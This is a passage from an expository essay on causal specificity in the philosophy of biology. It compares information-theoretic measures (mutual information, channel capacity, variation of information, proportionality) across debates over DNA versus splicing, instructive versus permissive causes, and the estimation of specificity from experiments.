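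Merging settings that have the same effect does not change capacity. The thousand-position dial has a capacity of 3.46 bits both before and after the manufacturer merges its 990 equivalent positions. The best distribution may leave out some settings. Suppose a lamp's switch has a third position that turns the lamp on or off at random. The specificity is 0.67 bits if the operator uses all three positions equally often, and 1 bit if the operator uses only the other two, equally often. Capacity is therefore the specificity an operator could achieve by choosing how often to use each setting, which may be far more than anyone achieves in practice.

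Capacity still depends on the background. In the model cell, the DNA's capacity is 1.8 bits if the polymerase is present 90% of the time and 2 bits if it is always present. Calculating capacity also requires a list of possible settings, and the argument about genes is partly about that list.

### DNA and alternative splicing

Supporters of causal parity mostly belong to developmental systems theory, which treats DNA as one part of an inherited system that also includes cell structures, chemical gradients and much else. They deny that "information", in any sense of the word, belongs to DNA and RNA alone. Stotz and Griffiths, in *Biological Information, causality and specificity*, trace talk of information in molecular biology to efforts to explain biological specificity, which they take to be the causal specificity of certain biological processes. If they are right, any cause that is specific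 enough has a claim to be informational, even if it is not a nucleic acid. So it matters whether DNA is uniquely specific, and alternative splicing is the hardest test of the claim that it is.

In eukaryotes, non-coding stretches called introns interrupt the coding stretches of a gene, called exons. The cell first copies the gene into a long RNA, the primary transcript. A molecular complex called the spliceosome then cuts out the introns and joins the exons into a messenger RNA (mRNA), from which the cell makes a protein. In alternative splicing, cells keep different exons of the same transcript, so one gene can produce many mRNAs. The fruit fly gene Dscam is an extreme case. It codes for a protein on the surface of nerve cells, and splicing can produce 38,016 versions of that protein.

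To compare the two causes, let R be the mRNA, D the gene that the cell copies and S the state of the splicing machinery. Griffiths and colleagues divide the specificity of splicing into two parts:

I(R;Ŝ) = I(R;Ŝ|D̂) + I(R;D̂).

I(R;Ŝ|D̂) is the information that splicing carries about the mRNA once someone has set the gene, and I(R;D̂) is the information that the choice of gene carries by itself. Their sum is the information that the gene and the splicing carry together. It equals the information from splicing alone only if each state of S belongs to a single gene, so that anyone who knows how the machinery is cutting a transcript also knows which transcript it is. The total for splicing then includes the choice of gene, so the useful comparison is between I(R;Ŝ|D̂) and I(R;D̂).

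| Case | Genes | Splice variants per gene | Splicing, once the gene is set | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dscam in a fly's brain | 1 | 38,016 | 15.2 bits | 0 bits |
| Human relatives of Dscam | 2 | 3 | 1.6 bits | 1 bit |
| An imagined family of genes for cell-adhesion proteins | 100 | 150 | 7.2 bits | 6.6 bits |

The figures are the logarithms of the numbers of variants and genes. The imagined family has 15,000 possible mRNAs, and log₂ 15,000 is 13.87 bits, of which 7.23 come from splicing and 6.64 from the choice of gene. DNA scores zero for the fly because the population consists of neurons in one brain, which all carry the same Dscam gene. DNA is not the more specific cause in any of the three cases, so Waters's claim that DNA is more specific than splicing fails if only the variation in these populations counts.

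Weber points out that these calculations do not quite follow the population's own variation, because Griffiths and colleagues had no data on how common each splice variant is and assumed that all were equally common. If one Dscam variant made up 90% of the mRNAs and the other 38,015 shared the remaining 10% equally, the specificity of splicing would fall from 15.2 bits to 2.0, which is still more than DNA's zero. The figure of 15.2 bits is the highest specificity that splicing could have with this number of variants, not a measurement of what happens in a fly's brain.

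Weber's main objection is that the result depends too heavily on the population, a problem that better data wouldn't solve. Some immature red blood cells make only one protein. Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg, in an experiment that helped to crack the genetic code, added an artificial RNA made of a single repeated base to a cell extract. The RNA sequence doesn't vary in either case, so its specificity is zero, yet biologists describe its role just as they do in any other cell. Waters could reply that if cells had only ever made one protein, nobody would think that RNA had a special role, and it would look like mere scaffolding for the protein. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, accepts that this weakens the objection but still wants an account that applies to each such cell individually.

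### Weber's biologically normal range

An alternative is to count every possible setting. DNA then has an enormous range, but so do parts of the cell that biologists regard as mere machinery, such as transfer RNAs (tRNAs). During protein assembly, each tRNA recognises a codon (three bases in the mRNA) and delivers the amino acid that the genetic code assigns to that codon.

Weber imagines someone changing the tRNAs after each amino acid joins the chain, so that the same codon can bring in a different amino acid each time. This person could make any protein from any mRNA of the right length, even one that repeats a single base. Changing the enzymes that load amino acids onto tRNAs would have the same effect. Nobody could carry out these interventions in practice, but the interventionist account doesn't require that. So tRNA is as specific a cause of proteins as mRNA is when all physically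 possible settings are counted, and INF alone cannot distinguish them.

To exclude such cases, Weber argues that some counterfactuals are more relevant than others. He borrows an example from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe about a student who has failed a test. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had not stayed up late drinking, but only the second possibility is worth her attention. In biology, Weber thinks the relevant possibilities are those that could come about through "biologically normal" interventions. These have to meet two conditions:

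1. The change could also result from a natural process, such as a spontaneous mutation or a copying error.
2. The organism could survive the change.

Together these conditions exclude the tRNA scenario. Changing all of a cell's tRNAs would alter every other protein the cell makes and kill the cell, which breaks the second condition. A very precise intervention might change only the few tRNA molecules about to add amino acids to one protein, then remove them straight afterwards. The cell might survive that, but no natural process would do it, so it breaks the first condition. Mutations in DNA meet both conditions, because they happen all the time and organisms survive many of them.

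Some mutations are fatal, however, so Weber has to make an exception for them. He counts a fatal mutation as normal by supposing that something else makes up for its harm, and argues that such a case is much closer to normal life than a cell whose genetic code keeps changing. He may be right, but the exception means DNA doesn't have to meet the survival condition in the way tRNA does.

In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber quantifies the comparison using a coding sequence of 999 bases, about the average length, which specifies a protein of 333 amino acids. Each position can hold any of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20³³³ possible proteins. If all of them are equally likely, the specificity of the DNA is log₂ 20³³³, or 1,439.2 bits (Weber gives 1,441.6).

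This is a channel capacity, although Weber does not call it one. Equally likely DNA sequences would not produce equally likely proteins, because the genetic code has six codons for some amino acids and only one for others. If all the codons that specify amino acids were equally likely, the specificity would be about 1,378 bits. The difference hardly matters for a comparison with splicing's 15.2 bits.

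A more serious objection is that almost none of these proteins will ever exist. Weber therefore also calculates a much smaller range, which includes only proteins that differ from the original in two places. There are 333 × 332 / 2 ways to choose the two places and, by his count, 20² ways to fill them:

log₂ [(333 × 332 / 2) × 20²] = log₂ 22,111,200 ≈ 24.4 bits.

He argues that two such mutations can easily occur within a few generations, so the comparison does not depend on long periods of evolution. The result is still well above 15.2 bits.

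The figure is somewhat too high. The factor of 20² includes cases in which an amino acid replaces itself. It also counts every amino acid as possible at every position, but a point mutation changes only one base in a codon, which can produce only four to seven other amino acids, depending on the codon. With that limit, two point mutations give between 19.8 and 21.4 bits.

Weber also compares the DNA of an average gene with the splicing of Dscam, a much longer gene. Dscam's coding sequence has about 6,000 bases, so its protein has about 2,000 amino acids. Even under the stricter count, two point mutations in that sequence give between 24.9 and 26.5 bits. Correcting both problems therefore doesn't change his conclusion for two mutations.

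### Whether splicing gets the same treatment

Griffiths and colleagues had anticipated a move like this and insisted that any limit on the range must apply equally to genetic and non-genetic causes. Weber appears to break this rule. He counts DNA sequences that could arise by mutation, whether or not they exist, but only the 38,016 splicing variants that cells can already make. The splicing machinery evolves too, and Griffiths and colleagues concluded that its biologically normal range must be larger than the variation in any actual population.

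Weber's answer relies on the fact that the spliceosome cuts a transcript only where it finds certain short sequences, which mark the beginning and end of each intron and a point inside it. To measure what splicing contributes, Weber holds the transcript fixed and varies only the splicing machinery. If a mutation made the spliceosome recognise different sequences, the transcript would be very unlikely to contain a full set of them in useful places, so the mutation would stop splicing altogether rather than produce a new set of variants. Evolution can also duplicate, shuffle or invert exons, but these changes alter the gene, so Weber does not attribute them to splicing.

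We can imagine a spliceosome that recognises a different sequence after every cut and so could make a vast number of mRNAs from one transcript. Weber excludes this for the same reason he excludes the constantly changing tRNAs, and here he does treat the two causes alike.

Weber's argument is weaker on splicing errors. Transcripts contain "cryptic" splice sites, which resemble normal ones so closely that the spliceosome occasionally cuts there by mistake. These errors come from the machinery and leave the transcript unchanged, so by his own rule they belong to splicing. He excludes them because they are rare and random. But point mutations in a given gene are also rare and random, and he counts all of them, so the charge of unequal treatment is fair here.

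Fixing the inequality might not change the ranking. Splicing would match two point mutations in Dscam only if errors multiplied the number of variants by between 840 and 2,600. Nobody in this exchange has estimated how many variants the errors could produce, so Weber's conclusion is likely but not proven.

Weber's figures, like those of Griffiths and colleagues, depend on treating all the variants as equally likely. Most copies of a gene in a population do not carry two new mutations. If one copy in a hundred did, with each of Weber's 22 million proteins equally likely among them, and the rest were unchanged, the specificity of the DNA would be about 0.3 bits. Weber's figures can be defended as a measure of what DNA could do rather than how often it does it, but the same defence would mean that the 15.2 bits for splicing need no data on how common the variants are.

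### How many mutations to allow

Weber (2017) drops the probabilities in another paper, *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes*. He instead counts how many different outcomes a cause can bring about, which he calls its range of influence, as long as the mapping is close to one-to-one. He also replaces biological normality, which he admits is a difficult concept, with degrees of biological possibility.

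The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined a "Library of Mendel" containing every possible genome. An organism is biologically possible relative to an existing genome if its own genome is accessible from that one. Maximilian Huber later made "accessible" more precise with edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string of letters into another. A genome that takes fewer changes to reach is more possible. For example, turning GGCTTC into AACTTC takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2.

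Weber uses this to compare DNA with tRNA. To make any protein that differs from the original in two places, an operator working on the DNA needs two changes, while one working on the tRNAs needs at least four, because the operator has to restore the normal tRNAs after each substitution for the rest of the protein to come out right. The operator working on the tRNAs would also have to replace all the cell's tRNA molecules each time, or catch the individual molecules about to deliver an amino acid. So tRNA has the same range of influence as DNA, but only at a lower degree of possibility.

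This improves on a simple division between normal and abnormal interventions because it explains why the tRNA scenario seems so contrived without ruling it out by definition. But it requires a way to compare the cost of changing DNA with the cost of changing something else. Huber's theory covers only strings of DNA letters, and Weber assumes that someone could extend it to tRNAs and spliceosomes. He also acknowledges that the degrees of possibility depend on the costs chosen. Different types of change could have different costs, for instance according to how much energy they use.

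For splicing, the result depends on how many mutations to allow. Weber allows two and counts 22 million proteins for a chain of 300 amino acids. That number belongs to his earlier example of 333, and the correct count for 300 is 17.9 million, still far above 38,016. But the same comparison within Dscam comes out differently with other numbers of mutations:

| Point mutations allowed in Dscam | Proteins available by changing the DNA | Proteins available by splicing |
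|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 38,016 |
| One | About 8,000 to 14,000 | 38,016 |
| Two | About 32 to 98 million | 38,016 |

These counts use the limit of four to seven new amino acids for each codon. Splicing has the larger range if only one point mutation is allowed, and DNA overtakes it if two are. Weber notes that insertions, deletions and other kinds of mutation would increase DNA's range quickly, so DNA might overtake splicing sooner if each of these counted as a single change. But a fly needs no mutations to make different Dscam proteins in different neurons. Weber claims only that DNA has the greatest range at some levels of biological possibility, which is true, but splicing has the greatest range at others.

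In a revised version of the paper, Weber describes a minimal consensus that biological causes differ in specificity. The polymerase example supports this, since a two-state cause can have at most 1 bit of specificity, while DNA can have far more if its sequence varies enough. This difference rules out a version of causal parity in which all the causes of a protein are equally specific.

Whether DNA or splicing is the more specific cause depends on the question, so measurements of specificity do not show that DNA is uniquely specific. To explain why two neurons in the same fly have different Dscam proteins, we should count the variation within that brain, which makes splicing the more specific cause. If we want to know how the protein might change over a few generations, we should count mutations, and DNA then has a much larger range than splicing. Weber prefers to count what mutation could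 produce because he thinks it fits what biologists usually want to explain. Calculating specificity in bits cannot establish whether he is right about biologists' interests.

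## Separating a wide range of effects from a one-to-one mapping

Woodward's condition INF combines two separate properties, so a single figure in bits does not fully describe a cause's specificity, even when people agree on which settings to count and how likely each one is. Bourrat distinguishes a cause's range of influence, which grows with the number of distinct effects it can bring about, from its one-to-one specificity, which is highest when each state of the cause goes with exactly one state of the effect. For example, a reliable switch has a small range but perfect one-to-one specificity.

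He argues that interventional mutual information measures only the range of effects. In his example, a gene in one strain of bacteria has four variants, two of which make the bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In a second strain, the same gene has two variants, one of which gives resistance. If all the variants are equally likely, the gene has 1 bit of specificity for resistance in both strains. But swapping one variant for another at random always changes whether the bacteria are resistant in the second strain, and does so two times out of three in the first.

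### Variation of information

To measure the one-to-one sense, Bourrat uses a quantity called variation of information:

VI(Ĉ;E) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E).

The first term is the uncertainty about the effect that remains once the setting is known. The second is the uncertainty about the setting that remains once the effect is known, which equals H(Ĉ) − I(Ĉ;E). Both terms are zero when the match is perfect. A higher value means a worse match, so the formula measures a lack of one-to-one specificity.

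The raw figure can mislead when causes differ in their number of settings. If a switch has no connection to a light that goes on and off by chance, each term is 1 bit and the variation of information is 2 bits. The loose eight-station dial, which hits the chosen station half the time, has a variation of information of 3 bits, so by the raw figure it is a worse match than the disconnected switch. Bourrat therefore divides by H(Ĉ,E), the joint uncertainty about the setting and the effect, which equals I(Ĉ;E) + VI(Ĉ;E). The result ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no connection. The disconnected switch scores 1 and the loose dial scores 0.67.

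| Cause, with equally likely settings | Mutual information | Uncertainty left about the effect | Uncertainty left about the setting | Variation of information | Normalised variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Reliable eight-position dial | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Eight-position dial with two positions for each of four stations | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 |
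| Loose eight-position dial | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 3 bits | 0.67 |

The switch and the reliable dial have the same variation of information and differ only in mutual information, so neither measure can replace the other.

Dividing by the joint uncertainty has the drawback of making the score depend on range again. If every station has exactly two positions on the dial, the variation of information is 1 bit however long the dial is. But the normalised figure is 0.5 for a dial with four positions, 0.33 for one with eight and 0.1 for one with 1,024. Lower figures are better, so the longer dial scores better even though each station still has two positions.

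Adding the two terms also hides how much each contributes. The small many-to-one and one-to-many mappings both have a mutual information of 1 bit and a variation of information of 1 bit. Only the separate terms show that the many-to-one mapping has redundant settings and the one-to-many mapping has unpredictable results.

### Connectedness and repertoire

Ferreira Ruiz argues that this duality is part of the idea of specificity itself and that better measurement will not remove it. She calls the two components repertoire, the number of states that the cause and the effect can take, and connectedness, the requirement that the mapping between them be one-to-one or close to it. A large repertoire does not guarantee an orderly mapping, and an orderly mapping can hold between any number of states.

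She illustrates this with three car radios. The first has a dial with 20 positions, each with a different station. The second has four positions and picks up four stations in a small village. It differs from the first only in repertoire. The third also has 20 positions, but 12 carry the same programme of Genesis songs, three carry the same country music, and the other five each carry something different. It differs from the first in connectedness.

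If all dial positions are equally likely, the mutual information is 4.32 bits for the first radio, 2 bits for the second and 1.93 bits for the third. The third radio has slightly lower mutual information than the second, despite offering seven programmes rather than four, because most random turns of its dial bring in Genesis. Its variation of information is 2.39 bits, compared with zero for the other two.

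A switch could go at either end of a scale of specificity, because it has the smallest possible repertoire but perfect connectedness. Philosophers usually put it at the bottom, but Ferreira Ruiz points out that this assumes repertoire matters more than connectedness.

She also claims that mutual information misrepresents both components, because it ignores the cause's full range and considers only how one particular setting maps to the effect. This is mistaken, because H(E|Ĉ) averages over all the settings, and the number of settings limits how high the mutual information can be. Her main point does not depend on this criticism, since very different mappings can have the same mutual information.

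Ferreira Ruiz sees two ways to respond. One is to treat repertoire and connectedness as separate properties and compare causes on each. People would then have to say which property they mean when they call one cause more specific than another, and there would be no overall answer when each cause ranks higher on one of them. She also doubts that either property alone captures what seems special about DNA. The other way is to keep the combined idea and accept that it cannot rank every pair of causes. Comparison is still straightforward when two causes are equal on one component and differ on the other, and it should be when one cause ranks higher on both. She concludes that specificity is a real feature of some causes but may not be the best argument for either side of the dispute about causal parity.

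### Instructive and permissive causes

Developmental biologists distinguish instructive causes, which determine what develops, from permissive causes, which only allow it to develop. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells, now called the organizer, in a salamander embryo and produced an embryo with two heads. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build a head and that the organizer only triggered the process, though biologists had first supposed that it gave those cells instructions.

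Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, tested this idea and found it too simple. He began with a radio that has an on/off switch and an eight-position dial, with all settings equally likely. The dial does nothing when the radio is off, so its specificity for what a listener hears is 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for the switch. Calcott calls this a competitive analysis because it compares how much each cause controls the same effect. A hierarchical analysis instead examines how one cause changes what another does. In the radio, turning the switch on raises the dial's specificity from 0 to 3 bits.

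A radio's switch always works as a switch, however, and Calcott wanted a model in which one cause could turn another into a switch. He imagined a board with two slots at the top, four buckets at the bottom and pins in between, and called it a Waddington box after the biologist Conrad Waddington, who compared a developing cell to a ball rolling through a landscape of valleys. The two slots represent the presence or absence of a signal such as the organizer's. The pins represent the genes. Calcott simulated 3,306,664 layouts of the pins, four of which illustrate his argument:

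| Layout of the pins | Where a ball from each slot lands | Specificity of the slots for the buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | Any bucket, with opposite leanings for the two slots | 0.18 bits |
| One funnel | Bucket 3 from either slot | 0 bits |
| Two wide channels | Bucket 1 or 2 from the first slot, 3 or 4 from the second | 1 bit |
| Two narrow channels | Bucket 2 from the first slot, 3 from the second | 1 bit |

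The wide and narrow channels have the same mutual information, but only the narrow channels, the last layout, let the slots switch reliably between two definite results. Calcott distinguishes the two layouts by what he calls precision. A cause is precise when I(Ĉ;E) equals H(E), so that its setting leaves no uncertainty about the effect. The narrow channels meet this condition, unlike the wide ones. The single funnel also meets it, but only because the ball always lands in the same bucket, so a permissive cause needs some specificity as well as precision.

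On Calcott's account, a permissive cause has few settings but precisely controls an effect with more possible states than it could select on its own. An instructive cause in the background must have narrowed the results. In the box, the pins are the instructive cause. The simulated layouts produce 5,683 different mappings from slots to buckets, and the pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for which mapping holds. This role doesn't show up in a competitive analysis, where the pins, averaged over everything else, have only 0.26 bits of specificity for the buckets, while the slots have 0.67. However, the 8.2 bits and the 0.67 bits are for different effects. Calcott also counts two mappings as different however slightly their probabilities differ, and a coarser count would give the pins fewer bits.

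Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, made three objections. The first is that Calcott treated INF as the whole of Woodward's account and overlooked one-to-one specificity. The second is that precision only requires H(E|Ĉ) to be zero, which is one of the two terms of variation of information, so precision is part of something Woodward had already described. The third is that a competitive analysis can draw the distinction after all if it uses both measures. For Bourrat, a permissive cause has less range and a less one-to-one mapping than the effect's other causes, and an instructive cause has more of both.

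He applies this to Calcott's radio with different numbers of dial positions:

| Dial positions | Mutual information, dial | Mutual information, switch | Normalised variation, dial | Normalised variation, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The first row also describes the model cell with four DNA sequences and a polymerase that is present half the time. With ten or more positions, the dial scores higher on both measures and counts as instructive. With fewer, as in Calcott's original eight-position radio, the switch has the more one-to-one mapping, and Bourrat says the distinction loses its appeal.

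The change at ten positions is an artefact of normalising. Without normalising, the dial's variation of information is exactly 1 bit higher than the switch's in every row, so the dial never becomes the more one-to-one cause. The classification also depends on how often the radio is on. If the four-position radio is on 90% of the time instead of half the time, the dial's mutual information rises well above the switch's, as the DNA's did in the model cell. The dial's normalised variation is then 0.27 and the switch's 0.79, so the dial counts as instructive.

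Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, accepted that precision is related to one-to-one specificity but saw no reason to combine the two measures. DNA has an enormous range of effects, but its mapping is far from one-to-one because many sequences produce the same protein, so a cause central to the debate might not fit either of Bourrat's categories. Calcott also disputed Bourrat's view of the biology, in which a permissive cause is a background condition, like the oxygen around a match, and an instructive cause is a trigger, like striking the match. The organizer is a trigger, yet biologists decided that it was permissive.

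In *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity*, Bourrat pointed out in reply that most of the biologists he had quoted do use "permissive" for background conditions. In one textbook example, a signal from the developing eye instructs nearby tissue to form a lens, while the material that supports the cells is permissive. The word seems to have at least two uses. Bourrat also showed that his measure separates the wide channels from the narrow ones, because the slot can always be inferred from the bucket in both layouts and only H(E|Ĉ) differs.

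Precision is one term of variation of information, as Bourrat says, but Calcott is right that averaging over the other causes can hide how one cause controls the effect of another. On the staircase with two light switches, suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Each switch then has zero mutual information with the light and a normalised variation of 1, the worst possible scores. But when one switch is held fixed, the other controls the light completely, and moving the first reverses the effect of the second. No pair of averages like Bourrat's could show this. The hierarchical analysis does, and Bourrat accepts that holding other variables fixed is an important part of experimental science.

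Neither analysis requires two kinds of causation. The philosopher Kolja Ehrenstein also denies that permissive and instructive causes are a genuine case of causal pluralism, according to a review of his *Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences* in BJPS Review of Books.

### The grain of description

All these figures depend on how finely people divide the cause and the effect into states. Merging settings that have the same effect, and adding up their probabilities, leaves the mutual information unchanged but lowers the variation of information. If a manufacturer merges the duplicate positions on the eight-position dial, the mutual information stays at 2 bits while the variation of information falls from 1 bit to zero. Merging the bacterial gene's four variants into "resistant" and "not resistant" likewise makes the first strain look just like the second, so one-to-one specificity appears to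 depend on how people label the states.

Merging states cannot remove every mismatch without losing information. For example, if the positions and stations of the loose dial are merged into neighbouring pairs, the dial brings in the chosen pair three-quarters of the time, but the mutual information falls from 1.5 bits to 0.94. Merging settings with different effects always loses information if each setting has some chance of being chosen. So if a merger improves the match without reducing the mutual information, the earlier mismatch came from the description. If every merger reduces it, the mismatch is in the causal relation, at least relative to the finest states on the list.

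In *Comparing Causes*, Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz turn this into a rule for choosing a grain. As Bourrat reports it, the rule is to merge states so that the entropies of the cause and the effect are as low as possible while their mutual information stays as high as possible. This makes the cause proportional to its effect by removing detail that makes no difference to the effect. Bourrat thinks the rule works for a single experiment but not for a wider research programme. After the merger, making the first strain resistant means introducing either of two variants at random, while making the second strain resistant means introducing one particular variant. Since these are different physical interventions, he would keep the variants separate and choose the grain that works best across the whole class of cases. He admits that any case belongs to many classes, which may favour different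 grains, and he leaves that problem unsolved.

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, measure proportionality by dividing the mutual information by the joint uncertainty:

PROP = I(Ĉ;E) / H(Ĉ,E).

This measure is 1 minus Bourrat's normalised variation of information, so "one-to-one specificity" and "proportionality" can name the same number. They also divide the mutual information by H(E) to get the share of the effect's uncertainty that the cause removes, and by H(Ĉ) to get the share of the cause's variation that matters to the effect. They base the probability of each value of the cause on how often it occurs naturally.

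Suppose the pigeon that pecks at red cards sees eight equally common shades, four of them red and four blue. Whether we describe the cards by shade or just by colour, the mutual information is 1 bit and the cause removes all uncertainty about pecking. But proportionality is 1/3 for the shades and 1 for the two colours, so the coarser description is more proportional without giving any more control. Gebharter and Eronen asked whether higher-level causes, such as mental states, can have powers independent of the physical states that realise them. They conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to that question and that specificity is much more informative.

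Proportionality also fails to determine which description is better if people are free to invent variables. Franklin-Hall (2014) develops this objection against Woodward in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*. Suppose a car crashes on a bend if it is going faster than 30 miles per hour. One variable has the values "over 30" and "not over 30". Another has only the values "50" and "20". Each matches crashing and not crashing perfectly, so if its two values are equally likely, its mutual information with crashing is 1 bit and the variation of information is zero. Requiring the variable to cover every possible speed would exclude the second, but Franklin-Hall argues that a general requirement to cover all possible causes leads to explanations so abstract that they are almost empty.

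The neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares coarse and fine descriptions of the same system in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), using the terms determinism and degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state leads reliably to one next state, and degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same one. In their standard form, for n equally likely settings and n possible effects,

determinism = 1 − H(E|Ĉ) / log₂ n

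degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n.

Subtracting degeneracy from determinism and multiplying by log₂ n gives the mutual information. The loose dial has a determinism of 0.5 and a degeneracy of 0. If the dial with duplicate positions reaches only four of the eight stations that exist, its determinism is 1 and its degeneracy is 0.33. The two terms therefore measure noise and duplication separately, whereas variation of information adds them together. They still depend on how finely the positions and stations are described. Describing the second dial as four positions for four stations removes the degeneracy, but the mutual information remains 2 bits.

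Anyone who publishes a specificity figure should list the states of the cause and the effect, explain why they chose those states rather than finer or coarser ones, give the probabilities of the settings, and say whether other causes were fixed or varied. The most useful numbers to report are H(Ĉ), H(E) and the two conditional entropies, since readers can calculate all the other measures from them. Each measure's name should appear with its formula, because Gebharter and Eronen use "specificity of the cause for the effect" for what Bourrat calls "specificity of the effect for the cause", and vice versa.

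Researchers should then repeat the calculation at other grains they could reasonably have chosen. For the first strain of bacteria, H(Ĉ) is 2 bits with four variants and 1 bit when they are merged into two, while H(E) is 1 bit and H(E|Ĉ) is zero in both cases. The gene therefore fully determines resistance at either grain, but its mapping is less one-to-one than the second strain's only if the four variants stay separate. A researcher who makes that comparison needs a reason for keeping them separate.

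## Estimating specificity from experiments

In the earlier examples of radios and switches, the probabilities were given, but an experimenter studying a real cause has to estimate them. The basic experiment is to choose a list of settings, apply them in random order, repeat each one many times and record the effect after every trial. The random order guards against drift. If the experimenter tries dial positions 1 to 8 in sequence while the radio warms up, temperature and position change together, and their effects can't be told apart.

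The share of trials at setting c that end in effect e is an estimate of p(e|ĉ). Putting these shares into the formula for I(Ĉ;E) gives the plug-in estimate. The number of trials at each setting doesn't have to match the intervention distribution, because any weights p(ĉ) can go into the formula afterwards. One experiment can therefore give estimates of the specificity at equal odds, the specificity in a population and the channel capacity.

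### Bias from small samples

With few trials, the plug-in estimate is too high on average. Suppose a switch is connected to nothing, a light goes on and off by chance, and an experimenter tries each switch position twice. In five out of eight such experiments, the light will be on more often in one position than in the other, and the estimate will be above zero. In one out of eight, it will be a full bit. No estimate can fall below zero to offset these errors, so the average is 0.28 bits, though the true value is zero.

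For larger experiments with m settings, n effects and N trials, the bias is approximately

(m − 1)(n − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The formula follows from a bias in estimating entropy. A small sample usually misses some of the variation, so an entropy calculated from N trials is too low by about (n − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. H(E) uses all N trials. H(E|Ĉ) is an average of entropies that each use only N/m trials, so it is too low by m times as much. Subtracting the first shortfall from the second gives the formula above.

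For eight settings, eight effects and 100 trials, the bias is 49/(200 × 0.693), or about 0.35 bits. A dial connected to nothing would seem to have a third of the specificity of a working switch. For a two-position switch with two effects, the same number of trials gives a bias of only 0.007 bits, so small experiments overestimate specificity more for causes with many settings. Reducing the dial's bias to 0.01 bits would take about 3,500 trials.

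The simplest correction is to subtract the formula's value from the estimate, but this works only if every effect can occur under every setting. On the reliable eight-station dial, each position always brings in the same station, so 13 trials per position give an estimate of exactly 3 bits. That estimate is already correct, and subtracting the formula's 0.34 bits would make it too low.

Another method is to shuffle the data. The researcher randomly re-pairs the recorded settings and effects, recalculates the information, and repeats this many times. Shuffling destroys any real connection between settings and effects, so the average of the shuffled values shows how much information arises by chance. If the original estimate is higher than nearly all the shuffled values, the cause probably has a real effect. Subtracting the average still overcorrects when the dial is reliable, because the shuffled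 data contain combinations of position and station that the dial never produces.

Extrapolation avoids most of this problem by measuring how the estimate changes with sample size. Suppose the estimate is 0.80 bits with all 100 trials and averages 1.15 bits with random halves of the data. The bias is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of trials, so halving the sample roughly doubles it. The increase of 0.35 bits is therefore about equal to the bias in the full-sample estimate, and subtracting it leaves about 0.45 bits.

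Estimates of channel capacity have an additional upward bias because the search for the best intervention distribution gives more weight to settings that looked distinctive in the sample, and some of them looked distinctive by chance.

### Continuous effects and observational data

Many effects, such as the brightness of a fluorescent protein, vary continuously. A researcher can sort the measurements into bins and treat each bin as a state. Wide bins hide real differences, while narrow bins increase the number of states and therefore the bias, so a trustworthy result should hold across a range of bin widths. If the effect follows a bell curve at each setting of the cause, its mean and variance are enough and no bins are needed. Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume a shape, and estimate how common each result is from its distance to the most similar results. *Information-theoretic analysis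 of multivariate single-cell signaling responses* describes another method, which uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of each setting given the response and suits responses that consist of many measurements.

Sometimes nobody can set the cause. Simoes and colleagues warn that biased selection of cases, like a common cause, can then make ordinary mutual information misleading. Observations can replace interventions if the cause varied as though someone had randomised it. They can also do so if researchers have measured a set of background variables B that accounts for all the common causes, and if every setting of C occurs at every value of B. They can then calculate

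p(e|ĉ) = Σ_b p(b) p(e|c, b).

For the ice-cream shop, this means comparing days with the same weather, which correctly gives shorts-wearing zero bits. B must not include effects of C, because holding them fixed would block part of C's effect. Observation can also hide a cause. For example, a thermostat that runs a heater hardest on the coldest days can keep the room's temperature unrelated to the heater's output.

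### Is a one-bit pathway a switch?

Cells respond to molecules outside them through signalling pathways, chains of reactions that usually begin at a receptor on the cell's surface. In *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011) studied the response to TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. They exposed mouse cells to various concentrations of TNF for 30 minutes, then measured, in thousands of individual cells, how much of the protein NF-κB was in the nucleus, where it activates inflammatory genes. The result is interventional because the experimenters set the dose. The channel capacity from dose to response was 0.92 ± 0.01 bits.

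Cheong and colleagues interpreted this to mean that a cell can distinguish roughly two concentrations of TNF, enough to detect whether it is present but little more. The intervention distribution that achieved the capacity seems to support their interpretation, since it gave more weight to low and high doses than to intermediate ones.

A two-position switch that fails about once in a hundred tries has a capacity of 0.92 bits, but a very noisy dial with many positions can have the same capacity. *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation* points out that a capacity of 1 bit does not guarantee that two signal intensities can be distinguished without error, and that it may allow several to be distinguished with some error.

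Responses to intermediate doses help show whether the pathway works like a switch or a loose dial. Cheong and colleagues found that the responses at every dose had a single, roughly bell-shaped distribution, as they would if the pathway worked like a loose dial. If it were a switch, each cell would be either off or on, and raising the dose would turn on more cells, so the responses to an intermediate dose would form two groups.

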